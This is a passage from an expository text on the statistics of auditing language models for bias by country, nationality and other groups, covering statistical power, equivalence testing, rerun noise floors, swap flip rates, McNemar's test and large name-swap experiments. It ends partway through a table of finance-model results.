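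When flags are rare, it is harder to show that a model favours a country than that it penalises one. If the usual flag rate is 10% and a country has 20 outputs, five or more flags would be significant, because chance would produce that many only about 4% of the time. But even zero flags would not be significant, because chance would produce that result about 12% of the time, so an auditor with 20 outputs per country could not detect favouritism, however strong it was.

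Real audits run into these limits. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audited a content-moderation system and found that the rate of wrongly flagged safe items was about 8 percentage points higher for items whose language the software could not identify than for items in English. But the comparison rested on two errors among 12 items in the first group and four among 46 in English. With samples this small, the test had about an 11% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The difference would have had to be about 36 to 41 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

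*KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict medical risk, estimated that a reliable test for a 5-point gap in error rates would need roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of its 78 groups was that large. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that nationality groups are often small to begin with. Combining 12 nationalities with nine ethnic backgrounds and a few other attributes gives 2,592 groups. They argue that when groups are small, the auditor has to decide who bears the burden of proof. An "optimist" assumes the model is fair until the data show otherwise, while a "pessimist" assumes it is unfair until the data show it is fair.

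Suppose the standard is that at least a certain share of the outputs about every country should go unflagged. In the ten-country audit, 88% of outputs about the worst-off country are unflagged, with a margin of error of about 3.8 points at the confidence level Himmelreich and colleagues use. The optimist would accept a claim that the model meets a standard of 91.8% for every country, because the data do not rule it out, while the pessimist would accept only that it meets a standard of 84.2%.

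If the auditor had collected 50 outputs per country instead of 200 and found the same rates, the optimist would accept a claim of 95.5% and the pessimist only 80.5%. Under the optimist's rule, an auditor can therefore get a higher figure by collecting less data. When Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on increasingly large samples of standard datasets, the optimist's figure tended to rise anyway, because the models improved with more training data, which doesn't happen when an auditor collects more outputs from a finished model.

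### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference. If the data do not contradict that assumption, the auditor has learned little. In Hemerik's words, "we simply do not make a claim at all".

For example, the named pair in the ten-country audit had rates of 12% and 8%, a difference of 1.3 standard errors, which is short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. But even if these are the true rates, an audit of this size has only about a 27% chance of finding a significant difference, a probability known as the test's power. The true difference would have to be about 8 points, the audit's minimum detectable effect, for the power to reach the customary 80%.

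Differences smaller than 8 points can be real biases. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched for hidden biases in models' decisions and reported 52, with an average size of 3.4 points and a maximum of 6.0. Only 35 of them had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero, so not all are certain. Still, an audit that can reliably detect only differences of 8 points or more would miss most biases of this size.

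The problem gets worse when the auditor compares every country with every other. Ten countries make 45 pairs. If the model treats them all alike and the auditor tests each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 45 and so requires a p-value below about 0.001 for each pair.

The correction reduces false alarms but makes real differences harder to find. The chance of detecting a true gap between rates of 12% and 8% falls from 27% to about 3%, and the minimum detectable effect rises to about 12 percentage points. So a report that "no pair differed significantly after correction" is weaker evidence that the countries are equal than the same result without correction, even though it may sound more rigorous.

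An auditor who wants to show that two countries are nearly equal needs an equivalence test. The auditor chooses a margin, say 2 points, and starts by assuming that the true difference is at least that large. Hemerik describes the usual method, called two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the true difference is +2 points or more, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is −2 points or less. The auditor can claim equivalence only if the data rule out both hypotheses.

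At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2 points. For the pair with rates of 12% and 8%, the interval runs from about −1 to +9, so the pair fails the test. It would fail even if both measured rates were 10%, because the interval would run from about −5 to +5. With 200 independent outputs per country and flag rates near 10%, no result could show that the two rates are within 2 points of each other.

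If the two true rates are both 10%, the number of outputs needed per country for 80% power is

*n* = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.02² ≈ 3,850

That is 19 times as many as in the audit. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple the number, to about 15,400.

These numbers are for one pair. To claim that all ten countries are within 2 points of each other, the auditor needs all 45 pairs to pass. This claim needs no Bonferroni correction, because a single failure is enough to block it. But the highest and lowest countries also have to pass, and chance tends to widen the gap between them. The auditor would need about 8,000 outputs per country, or 80,000 in total, to succeed 80% of the time.

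The result depends heavily on the margin. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested whether nine group differences in one model had stayed the same over a year. Five of the nine passed with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, and none passed with a margin of 0.10. An auditor who picks the margin after seeing the results can choose one that gives the answer they want.

In *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, Koobs and Koning (2026) argue that auditors can rarely justify any particular margin and should not have to. They suggest reporting the smallest margin that the data support. For the pair with rates of 12% and 8%, the auditor would report with 95% confidence that the true difference is less than about 9 points. A reader who thinks a 5-point difference matters can then see that the audit does not rule one out.

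Some statisticians object that this is no longer a real test. The reported margin always passes because the auditor chose it to pass, and in an identical repeat of the study the same margin would pass only about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the reported margin is still guaranteed to exceed the true difference in at least 95% of studies, and that a bound on the difference is more useful than a verdict based on an arbitrary margin. Their reply seems right for country audits, because how much a difference matters depends on how a flag affects people.

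The auditor still has to fix the confidence level in advance. An auditor who tries 90%, 95% and 99% and reports the most convenient result loses the guarantee. Koobs and Koning give a more elaborate method that allows this choice.

### Opposite gaps that cancel across tasks

More data will not reveal differences that cancel out in the average. In the following invented example, a model flags two countries equally often overall but at very different rates in each task.

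| Task | Country A | Country B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 14% | 6% | +8 points |
| Visa letters | 6% | 14% | −8 points |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

With a million outputs per country, an auditor who looked only at the averages would be very confident that there is no gap. In the Qwen audit, the gaps between Christians and Muslims largely cancelled out in the averages.

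The zero gap also depends on giving both tasks equal weight. If four out of five real requests are for visa letters, the overall flag rates are 7.6% for Country A and 12.4% for Country B. An auditor therefore needs to know how often people use the model for each task to interpret an overall average.

Averaging can also shrink a gap without any cancelling. If a model has a 10-point gap in one task and none in four others, the average gap is 2 points. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found that models making decisions generally favoured African-American, female and younger people over 65-year-old European-American men. When models summarised texts about people, only GPT-3.5 showed any evidence of bias, and only when the text stated the person's background. Averaging the two tasks would have made the bias in decisions look smaller, although that is where bias is likely to do the most harm.

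*VIBE* (2026) found similar variation in twelve models that respond to recorded speech. It compared their responses to speakers with different accents and genders. Nearly all the models showed their smallest group differences when reviewing job candidates, and half showed their largest when giving advice.

An auditor can keep opposite gaps from canceling by averaging their sizes and ignoring their direction. In the example with news summaries and visa letters, this gives 8 points instead of zero. But chance gaps no longer cancel, so the average will be above zero even for a model that treats every country the same. The auditor therefore needs a baseline for noise, as in AgentFairBench. Another option is to report each task separately.

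Opposite effects can even cancel within a single task. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model that favours a group because of one feature and penalises it because of another. For example, a hiring model might give applicants from one country extra credit for speaking several languages but mark down their university degrees. That country's acceptance rate could match those of other countries, but a well-qualified applicant from there who speaks only one language would still be at a disadvantage.

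To detect this, Ferrara measures how much each feature contributed to each decision and trains a second model to guess a person's group from those contributions alone. If the guesses are better than chance, the first model uses different reasoning for different groups, even if its acceptance rates are equal.

### Equal averages with unequal tails

Many systems act only on scores above a threshold, so extreme scores may matter more than the average. Suppose a model's risk scores for people from two countries are normally distributed, with an average of 50 in both countries and a standard deviation of 10 in Country A and 15 in Country B. The table shows the share of people in each country who score above each of three thresholds.

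| Threshold | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84.1% | 74.8% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 75 | 0.6% | 4.8% |

The gap in average scores is zero. But if officials investigate everyone who scores above 75, people from Country B are almost eight times as likely to be investigated as people from Country A. If the threshold is 40, people from Country A are more likely to be investigated. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) describes the same pattern in candidate selection. When a selector applies one threshold to everyone and accepts only a small share, more of the successful candidates come from the group whose scores vary more.

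A small difference in averages can also have a large effect on how many people score above a threshold. For example, if scores in two countries are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 and averages of 50 and 52, 0.62% of people in the first country score above 75, compared with 1.07% in the second. If a score above 75 triggers an investigation, people in the second country are about 70% more likely to be investigated.

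AgentFairBench contains a possible example. When Sonnet made hiring decisions directly, the groups' average scores were less than 3 points apart on the 100-point scale. But it advanced 50.0% of applicants with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77, which is below the four-fifths threshold. Each group had only 48 decisions, so the difference is seven decisions, and a larger study might well find a smaller gap.

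Equal flag rates can also hide a difference between groups. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) considers two groups with the same range of true values, where the selector judges one group less accurately than the other. Even if the selector picks the same share of each group, those picked from the group judged less accurately will have lower true values on average.

Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 travellers from each of two countries carry prohibited goods, and that a border agency's model flags 100 out of every 1,000 from each country. Of the 100 flagged, 80 from the first country carry prohibited goods but only 40 from the second do, because the model has less information about the second country. The flag rates are identical, but the agency searches 20 innocent travellers from the first country and 60 from the second.

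## Repeated runs and swapped labels: how to read a flip rate

The auditor in the ten-country example also reported two flip rates. Swapping the country changed 6% of the labels, and rerunning identical inputs changed 5.5%. A model can treat two countries quite differently while the flip rate barely rises, so the difference of half a percentage point doesn't show that the country hardly matters.

### What each flip rate measures

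The rerun flip rate, or instability floor, measures only the system's randomness. The paraphrase flip rate measures that randomness plus the effect of wording. The swap flip rate measures randomness plus the effects of changing the country and of using a different word, since a model may respond differently to a rare name regardless of what it refers to.

A swap flip rate therefore means little without the model's floor, the rate at which labels change when the same prompt is run again. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a swap flip rate of 6% means that the new country name changed 6% of the labels. If the floor is also 6%, the auditor would expect as many changes even if the country name stayed the same.

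Bellibatlu and colleagues came close to making this mistake in a pilot study of a medical AI agent, with six decisions for each of four invented patients. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, changed six of the 24 decisions, while rerunning the original description changed five. Without the rerun, the six changes might have looked like a first sign of bias. The team later found that one step of the original run had used different wording, so the pilot is not evidence for or against bias.

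The pilot also included two controls for the effect of a new word. One added an irrelevant detail, the patient's eye colour, and changed two decisions. The other used an invented nationality and changed one. Bellibatlu and colleagues would treat a group difference as credible only if it exceeded the flip rates for the rerun and both controls. An auditor comparing countries could use the name of an invented country in the same way.

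### How often a model disagrees with itself

In their main study, published in September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the floor with FairMedAgent, their software for testing medical agents. The agent assessed how urgent each case was, ordered tests, decided whether to admit the patient, prescribed drugs and wrote up the case. The researchers recorded six yes-or-no actions for each of sixteen invented patients and ran every case ten times without changing anything.

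Ten runs make 45 pairs, so the study had 4,320 comparisons. The agent's action differed in 374 of them, or 8.7% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 11.7%). The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, so the overall rate of 8.7% doesn't describe either action well.

The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so the high rate may come partly from a vague question. An auditor who asks a model to flag "risky" countries without defining risk could have the same problem.

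All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and action, so the entire floor came from the other 21. An auditor who tests only a few cases can easily include too many or too few of these unstable ones. An earlier version of the study, with four patients, gave a floor of 13.6%.

The floor also varied widely between models. The table shows the six main-panel models and gpt-oss-20b, an open model that the researchers ran through a hosting company to test the effect of temperature. Temperature is the main decoding setting, and at zero the model should always pick the likeliest word.

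| Model | Floor with random word choice | Floor at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 6.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | Not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 2.7% |

Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its floor. Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, the smallest models of known size, had the lowest and highest floors, respectively. The least stable action also varied between models. An auditor therefore needs to measure the floor separately for each model and each action.

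### Lowering the floor

An auditor can reduce the noise by running each prompt several times and taking the majority answer. For Claude Haiku, the noise floor fell from 8.7% to 6.3% with three runs and to 5.3% with five. The five-run figure is a 39% reduction (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%). Voting helps most when a model nearly always gives the same answer. If the model is evenly split on a prompt, the majority of five runs is just as unpredictable as a single run.

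Voting also changes what the auditor measures. Suppose a model flags a prompt 10% of the time for one country and 20% of the time for another. The chance of at least three flags in five runs is 0.9% for the first country and 5.8% for the second, so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 5. If the product gives users one answer per request, an auditor who uses voting would understate the gap.

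Setting the temperature to zero removed the floor completely for three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but not for gpt-oss-20b, which ran on the hosting company's servers. A likely reason is that such servers process many customers' requests together. The mix of requests can change the order in which the server adds numbers, which changes the rounding and occasionally the answer.

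The floor depends on the hardware and software as well as the model. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) looked at decisions that changed when a model ran with less precise arithmetic. Of the decisions that changed on at least one of two Nvidia chips, only 38% changed on both. For two programs running the model on the same chip, the overlap was 19%, which is close to chance.

Even when temperature zero removes the floor, it can mislead auditors about a product that runs at a higher temperature. If changing the country raises the chance of a flag from 49% to 51%, the label at temperature zero changes every time. If it raises the chance from 10% to 40%, the label never changes, although people from the second country would get four times as many flags in the real product. The auditor should measure the floor and the swaps at the product's own settings.

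### Why a real difference adds few flips

Bellibatlu and colleagues derive an exact relation between the floor and the swap flip rate. Suppose a model flags a prompt with probability *p* when it names Country A and probability *q* when it names Country B. If the runs are independent, the labels differ when the model flags A but not B, or B but not A:

expected swap flips = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*

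Two runs about Country A differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs about Country B with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of these two floors is:

average floor = *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*²

Subtracting the average floor from the expected swap flips leaves *p*² + *q*² − 2*pq*, which is (*p* − *q*)². So:

**expected swap flips = average floor + (*p* − *q*)²**

For example, if the model flags A 20% of the time and B 30% of the time, the floors are 32% and 42%, which average 37%. The expected swap flip rate is 38%. The 10-point difference between A and B adds only one point to the flip rate, and a 5-point difference would add a quarter of a point.

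For a set of prompts, the excess over the floor is the average of the squared differences. In the ten-country audit, assume that the 6% comes from swapping two countries and that the 5.5% is the average of their floors. The excess is half a point, or 0.005, and its square root is about 0.07. So the typical shift in the chance of a flag is about 7 percentage points per prompt. (This is a root-mean-square average, which gives extra weight to large shifts.)

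Very different patterns of treatment would produce the same two flip rates, as the following table shows.

| Effect of changing Country A to Country B | Difference between the countries' flag rates |
|---|---|
| Half the prompts become 10 points more likely to get a flag | 5 points |
| A quarter become 10 points more likely, and another quarter 10 points less likely | 0 points |
| One prompt in 50 becomes 50 points more likely | 1 point |
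| One prompt in 200 goes from never getting a flag to always getting one | 0.5 points |

The swap flip rate sets an upper limit on the difference between the two countries' flag rates. If 6% of labels change, the flag rates on the prompts tested cannot differ by more than 6 points, even if every change goes against the same country. A very low flip rate is therefore some evidence against a large average gap on those prompts. A 6% flip rate is much weaker evidence when the average flag rate is only 10%.

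Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If each flip rate comes from 2,000 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the half-point excess runs from about −0.9 to +1.9 points. The data would then fit both a model that ignores the country and one with a typical shift of about 14 points per prompt.

The auditor has to measure the floor for both countries. Suppose the model flags a prompt 60% of the time for Country A and 100% of the time for Country B. Two runs of the Country A prompt disagree 48% of the time, but swapping Country A for Country B changes the label only 40% of the time. An auditor who measured the floor for Country A alone would find fewer flips from swapping than from rerunning, even though the chance of a flag differs by 40 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the floor for only one description of the patient, so they do not use their own floors to test for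 bias.

### Which way the labels change

Flip rates ignore direction, so they cannot show whether the changes favour one country. The auditor can check this with McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant pairs, where the two outcomes differ. If the country has no effect on any prompt, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either country.

Suppose the auditor runs 2,000 prompts once for each of two countries and the label changes in 120 of them. The flip rate is 6%, however those changes split between the countries. If 60 go against each country, there is no sign that the model favours either. If 75 go against Country B and 45 against Country A, the p-value is about 0.008, which is good evidence of a difference.

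The test needs only one run per country for each prompt and no estimate of the floor, but it does need enough discordant pairs. With five, the p-value is 0.0625 even if all five go the same way, so the result cannot be significant at the 5% level. At a flip rate of 6%, an auditor with 50 prompts would expect only three.

When the effects mostly go in the same direction, McNemar's test is far more sensitive than a comparison of flip rates. If half the prompts become 10 percentage points more likely to get a flag, the test would detect this 80% of the time with about 200 prompts. Distinguishing a 6% swap flip rate from a 5.5% floor equally reliably would take about 34,000 pairs for each rate.

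McNemar's test can still miss effects that go in opposite directions in different cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits in which changing the patient's description had no effect, raised the chance of an action by up to 10 points in every case, or raised it in half the cases and lowered it in the other half. The table shows how often the test gave a significant result.

| Number of cases | No effect | Same direction | Opposing directions |
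|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |

With 300 cases, the test nearly always detected the effects that went in the same direction and almost never detected the opposing ones. Yet the flip rates were almost the same, at 12.2% and 11.7%.

The auditor can look for opposing effects by choosing groups of prompts in advance, such as news summaries and visa letters, and testing each group separately. The auditor can also run each prompt many times for both countries. Ten runs per country give 100 pairs per prompt that compare the two countries and 90 that compare a country with itself. The difference between the two flip rates estimates the average squared shift, in which shifts in opposite directions cannot cancel out. This method is poor at detecting small shifts, but it can reveal large ones that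 McNemar's test misses.

### Job evaluations in contact centres

Companies already use language models to judge employees' phone calls. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) gave 18 models 3,000 real transcripts and asked questions such as whether the employee had greeted the customer. They changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the employee's name, and counted how often a "yes" became a "no" or the reverse. They also measured the average absolute change in scores, such as the model's confidence in its answer.

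To measure noise, they ran the original transcripts several times. For three models, the table compares this baseline noise with the flip rate averaged over all kinds of change.

| Model | Flip rate after changes | Rerun baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.41% | 1.33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 9.00% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 have similar flip rates, but for different reasons. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave consistent answers to the original transcripts, so the edits probably caused nearly all its flips. Most of DeepSeek-R1's flips would have happened without the edits. Claude 4 Sonnet's flip rate is about 4 points above its baseline, which implies that the edits typically shifted the chance of a "yes" by roughly 20 percentage points, assuming the baseline is the same for the edited transcripts.

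Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that the models respond systematically to the edits and that the effects are fairness violations. The comparison with reruns supports the claim that some edits affect the models' outputs. It does not show that any group does worse, because neither the flip rate nor the absolute change in scores records the direction of a change.

The results also don't show how much of the effect comes from identity. Changing the cues to the employee's gender flipped 6.78% of answers on average. Changing only names flipped 6.02% when the names signaled ethnicity and 6.25% when they signaled religion. But making the employee's language more or less polite flipped 6.93%, and changing its formality flipped 7.07%. The identity edits changed no more answers than the style edits, so the models may simply be sensitive to small changes in the text.

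The evidence for an effect of identity is somewhat stronger for edits that also added cultural expressions, such as "Inshallah" or a few words of Spanish. These edits flipped 9.71% of answers for ethnicity and 9.24% for religion, but they also changed more of the text than a new name does. A fair comparison would need an edit of the same length with no link to any group.

Adding notes from the employee's past coaching, a change unrelated to identity, had the largest effect. It flipped 16.44% of answers, although the call itself was the same. A company that gave the model such notes more often for one country's staff could create a gap between countries even if the model ignored nationality.

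### Why flips and fairness can come apart

Some labels should change when the group changes. In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether an American from a given group would believe a claim. They then swapped the person's group, for example from rural to urban, and kept the claim the same. If rural and urban people differ in how often they believe the claim, an accurate model may have to change its prediction.

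Borah and colleagues selected claims that people in the different groups had believed equally often, so that no real difference between the groups could justify a flip. Knowing a person's group did not help predict the answer for these claims, so a high flip rate suggested that the model was relying on a shortcut, possibly a stereotype. Swapping education or rural or urban residence tended to produce the highest rates. Auditors comparing countries could use the same method by choosing cases where outside evidence shows that the correct label is the same for both countries.

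Borah and colleagues warn that even these flips do not prove stereotyping, and that a low flip rate does not guarantee fairness. A model can ignore a stated group and still respond to other details that go with it. A hiring model might give the same score when an auditor changes "Nigerian" to "Norwegian" but mark down a degree from the University of Lagos. The auditor would find no flips as long as the degree stayed the same.

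A model can also have a low flip rate because it is bad at its task. A model that flags every output never changes its label, whichever country is in the prompt. In the study by Borah and colleagues, Mistral had the lowest flip rates overall, but on the larger of the two datasets it predicted people's answers correctly only 70% of the time, compared with 96% for Qwen.

### Irrelevant details in risk scores

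An auditor who works with numerical scores has no flips to count but still needs a floor. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked four models to score each of 50 invented psychiatric patients on their risk of needing to go to hospital. Each patient started with 15 relevant features. The researchers then added details they considered irrelevant, such as eye colour or liking chocolate, five at a time up to 50. They used four styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, for 44,000 runs in all.

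They measured instability as the absolute difference between the average scores with and without the added details. This difference rose most when they added the first five details, and they conclude that even a little irrelevant information can change a score.

Random variation could explain part of that first rise. The average of five runs varies by chance, and absolute differences do not cancel out when averaged. If scores from identical inputs have a standard deviation of 4 points, two averages of five runs will differ by about 2 points on average. The measure starts at zero only because the original score is compared with itself. Panda and colleagues could have measured this noise by running the original profiles another five times and comparing the two averages.

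The later rise is harder to explain this way, unless the scores also became noisier as the profiles grew longer. GPT-4o mini's instability kept increasing as the researchers added details, with all four prompt styles. Gemini 2.5 Flash's instability increased significantly with only one of them.

The explanations also suggest that the models used some of the details. In one explanation, being bilingual lowered the risk score by 0.5, supposedly because it protects the mind and helps with social connection. In another, having a driving licence raised the score by 0.5. But the sizes and directions of these effects varied between patients, and an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its score. Some of the details, such as exercise and relationship status, could be relevant to a psychiatrist too.

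In country audits that use real documents, scores may be less stable for one country's applicants if their files contain more personal detail, and more of those scores may cross a threshold by chance. The auditor should give every country's prompts the same amount of background information.

### Measuring and reporting flips

The following procedure extends the one that Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend.

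1. **Fix the setup.** Use the settings of the real product, and add the hardware and serving software to the details on the fairness card. Define each label clearly enough that two people would apply it in the same way.
2. **Run both versions repeatedly.** Run each prompt several times for each of the two countries, in random order, so that a change in the service during the test does not affect only one country. Compare two countries at a time, because a flip rate over many countries at once has a higher floor.
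3. **Add controls.** Reword the prompts without changing the country, and swap in an invented country name. If a language model assigns the labels, also run it twice on the same output to see how much of the floor comes from the scorer.
4. **Report each task separately.** Give the swap flip rate next to the floors for both countries, with the number of prompts and pairs.
5. **Count the direction.** Report how many changes go against each country, the result of McNemar's test and the difference between the flag rates with its confidence interval.
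6. **Look for opposing effects.** Compare the direction of the changes between tasks, and use the repeated runs to find individual prompts with large shifts.

An auditor can reduce noise further by using the same random seed for both versions of a prompt. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) pairs its comparisons this way and reports the noise floor and the minimum detectable effect alongside its estimates. Sharing a seed makes the two runs dependent, so the auditor cannot estimate the squared shift by subtracting the noise floor from ordinary reruns, but McNemar's test still works.

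For one pair of countries in the ten-country audit, the results might look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts, each run once per country for the signed test | 2,000 |
| Swap flip rate | 6.0% (120 changes) |
| Floors, from repeated runs | 5.3% for Country A, 5.7% for Country B |
| Direction | 75 changes against B, 45 against A |
| McNemar's test | p ≈ 0.008 |
| Difference in flag rates | 1.5 points higher for B (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.6) |

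## Experiments that change only the country, nationality or language

In the last example, the model flagged prompts about Country B 1.5 percentage points more often than the same prompts about Country A. The auditor changed only the country's name, and chance would rarely produce such a lopsided split, so the name probably caused the difference.

### What a swap can identify

A swap experiment measures how a cue affects one model's outputs on the prompts tested. The cue is a word with many associations, and the experiment measures their combined effect. If "Syrian" lowers a tenant's score, the auditor does not know which association lowered it, because the model may link the word with a war, a religion and a level of income.

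The text also has to make sense with either name. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave four models opposing national views of 109 historical events and asked which view was correct. In one version they labelled each view with its country, and in another they swapped the labels, so that the Chinese view of a dispute with the United States appeared as the American one. For disputes between those two countries, Llama 4 Maverick rejected both views in 26% of answers with the correct labels and 76% with the swapped ones. The increase may simply be due to the mismatch between the labels and the views. An auditor who replaces "Ukraine" with "Portugal" in a real news report about shelling would have the same problem.

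Even a well-controlled experiment does not measure harm in use. Suppose a bank's model gives loan applications a slightly lower score when they mention a particular country. Whether anyone loses a loan depends on where the bank sets its threshold, whether an employee reviews the decision, and whether applications mention nationality at all. Real applicants from that country may also have different schools, employers and ways of writing, which the experiment holds fixed. The total harm could therefore be smaller or larger than the effect of the country's name alone.

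### An audit of 228 countries and territories

Elbouanani and colleagues ran by far the largest of these experiments, with 1.9 billion data points, each of which is one model's response to one sentence containing one name. Most concern politicians and companies, but about 177 million concern countries. These come from putting the names of 228 countries and territories into 4,050 sentences and testing each result under 192 conditions. The conditions combine sixteen open-weight models, three languages (English, Russian and Chinese) and four prompts, which differed in whether they included worked examples and whether the labels were words or numbers. Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Cohere released the models between December 2023 and April 2025, and newer ones have superseded them.

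The team read the probability that the model assigned to each label instead of sampling an answer, which avoids the noise from random word choice. For a name *e* in sentence *j*, the raw score is the average of the label weights *w*, weighted by those probabilities:

*s*(*e*, *j*) = Σ *w* × *P*(label | *e*, *j*)

They then standardised it against all the names tried in the same sentence:

δ(*e*, *j*) = (*s*(*e*, *j*) − mean of *s* in *j*) / (standard deviation of *s* in *j*)

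A country's score for a task is the average of δ over the sentences, and its overall score is the average over the four tasks.

In the credibility task, "Credible" has a weight of 2 and "Not Credible" a weight of 1. If a model gives "Credible" a probability of 6% when the sentence names Sweden, Sweden's raw score is 1.06. If the average across countries is 1.04 and the standard deviation is 0.02, Sweden gets +1 for that sentence. It would also get +1 with a raw score of 1.6, an average of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. In the first case, the model would label both Sweden and a typical country "Not Credible". In the second, it would label Sweden "Credible" and a typical country "Not Credible". The final score therefore measures a country's position relative to the others, but not how many labels its name changes.

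Western industrialised countries averaged +0.277 and countries of the Global South −0.053. Sweden had the highest score, at +0.62, followed by Denmark, Norway, Switzerland and Finland. North Korea had the lowest, at −1.26, followed by the Gaza Strip at −1.01 and Syria at −0.91. Richer countries scored higher than poorer ones in every task.

The West scores 0.33 higher than the Global South, measured in units of the spread between names within a single sentence. If those scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen Western country would outscore a randomly chosen country of the Global South in only about 59% of sentences. But effects peculiar to one sentence largely average out over thousands of sentences, while the lean towards the West remains. The countries' overall scores therefore lie close together, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 within each group. The difference between the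 groups is 1.94 times that standard deviation, a ratio called Cohen's *d*. Statisticians usually call anything above 0.8 large. In about 91% of pairs of one Western and one Global South country, the Western country would have the higher overall score.

Pooling the languages also makes the effect look milder than it is in English. For all the names together, including politicians and companies, the average size of the score was 0.203 in English and about 0.09 in Russian and Chinese. The direction stayed the same, and Russia and China each scored somewhat lower in their own language than in English.

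The effect on accuracy was much less consistent across countries. Elbouanani and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false labels. North Korea's F1 was 0.10 below the average for all countries, and 0.16 below it in the credibility task. The poorest quarter of countries also had significantly lower accuracy. But most countries were close to the average, and the best, Indonesia, was only 0.004 above it. For most countries, the name shifted the probabilities in a consistent direction but had little effect on how often the label was right.

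### How the map changes between tasks

In the credibility task and the humanitarian task, which asked how urgent a crisis was, the models favoured the Global North and penalised the Global South. Latin America was mostly neutral, apart from Venezuela. In the international law task, which asked how serious a violation was, the models judged the United States, Britain, China and Russia harshly and Ukraine and Taiwan leniently. In the sentiment task, most countries scored near zero. North Korea, Syria and Venezuela scored low in all four tasks.

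Israel shows the largest reversal that Elbouanani and colleagues describe for a country. Its score averaged +0.149 across three tasks but was −0.427 in the law task. The average of all four is 0.005, so an auditor who looked only at the overall score would call the models neutral towards Israel.

The humanitarian task had the sharpest contrast between rich and poor countries, but it provides the weakest evidence of bias. The design assumes that each sentence determines the correct label, regardless of country. The models' average F1 was 0.87 for credibility, which has two labels, and only 0.45 for humanitarian urgency, which has four. Part of that drop comes from having more labels. But some sentences may also leave it unclear whether a crisis is "High" or "Critical". A model could then reasonably take the country into account, and countries should not necessarily score equally.

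The researchers wrote their sentences with GPT-5.1, so they also checked whether real text gives the same results. They took sentences from news articles, tweets, financial reports and fact-checks, blanked out the names and had GPT-5.1 remove other identifying details. They then scored each name in both the real and the artificial sentences. The correlation between the two sets of scores was mostly above 0.8, with a low of 0.57. This is good evidence that artificial sentences can work, but the check covered only politicians, parties, companies and news sources, not countries. The audit also tested only short classification tasks, so it does not show how the models would describe these countries in an essay.

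### Ten countries and eight models that disagree

In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) drew a reassuring conclusion from a much smaller experiment. They created 1,720 profiles of investors from ten countries, with two men's and two women's names per country and 43 profiles per name. Eight models estimated each investor's risk tolerance on a scale from −14 to 28. The researchers calculated the correct score with a formula that used facts such as age, income and debt, but not country or gender.

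The table shows the countries with the lowest and highest average scores for each model. All eight models are now superseded.

| Model | Lowest country | Highest country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | China, 14.36 | Indonesia, 14.80 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | China, 10.94 | Indonesia, 11.96 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Singapore, 12.89 | Nigeria, 13.33 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Australia, 11.89 | Nigeria, 12.55 | 0.66 |
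| DeepSeek-V3 | Australia, 11.85 | Nigeria, 12.34 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | India, 11.87 | Nigeria, 12.39 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | India, 13.40 | Nigeria, 14.12 | 0.72 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Australia, 13.58 | Brazil, 14.34 | 0.76 |

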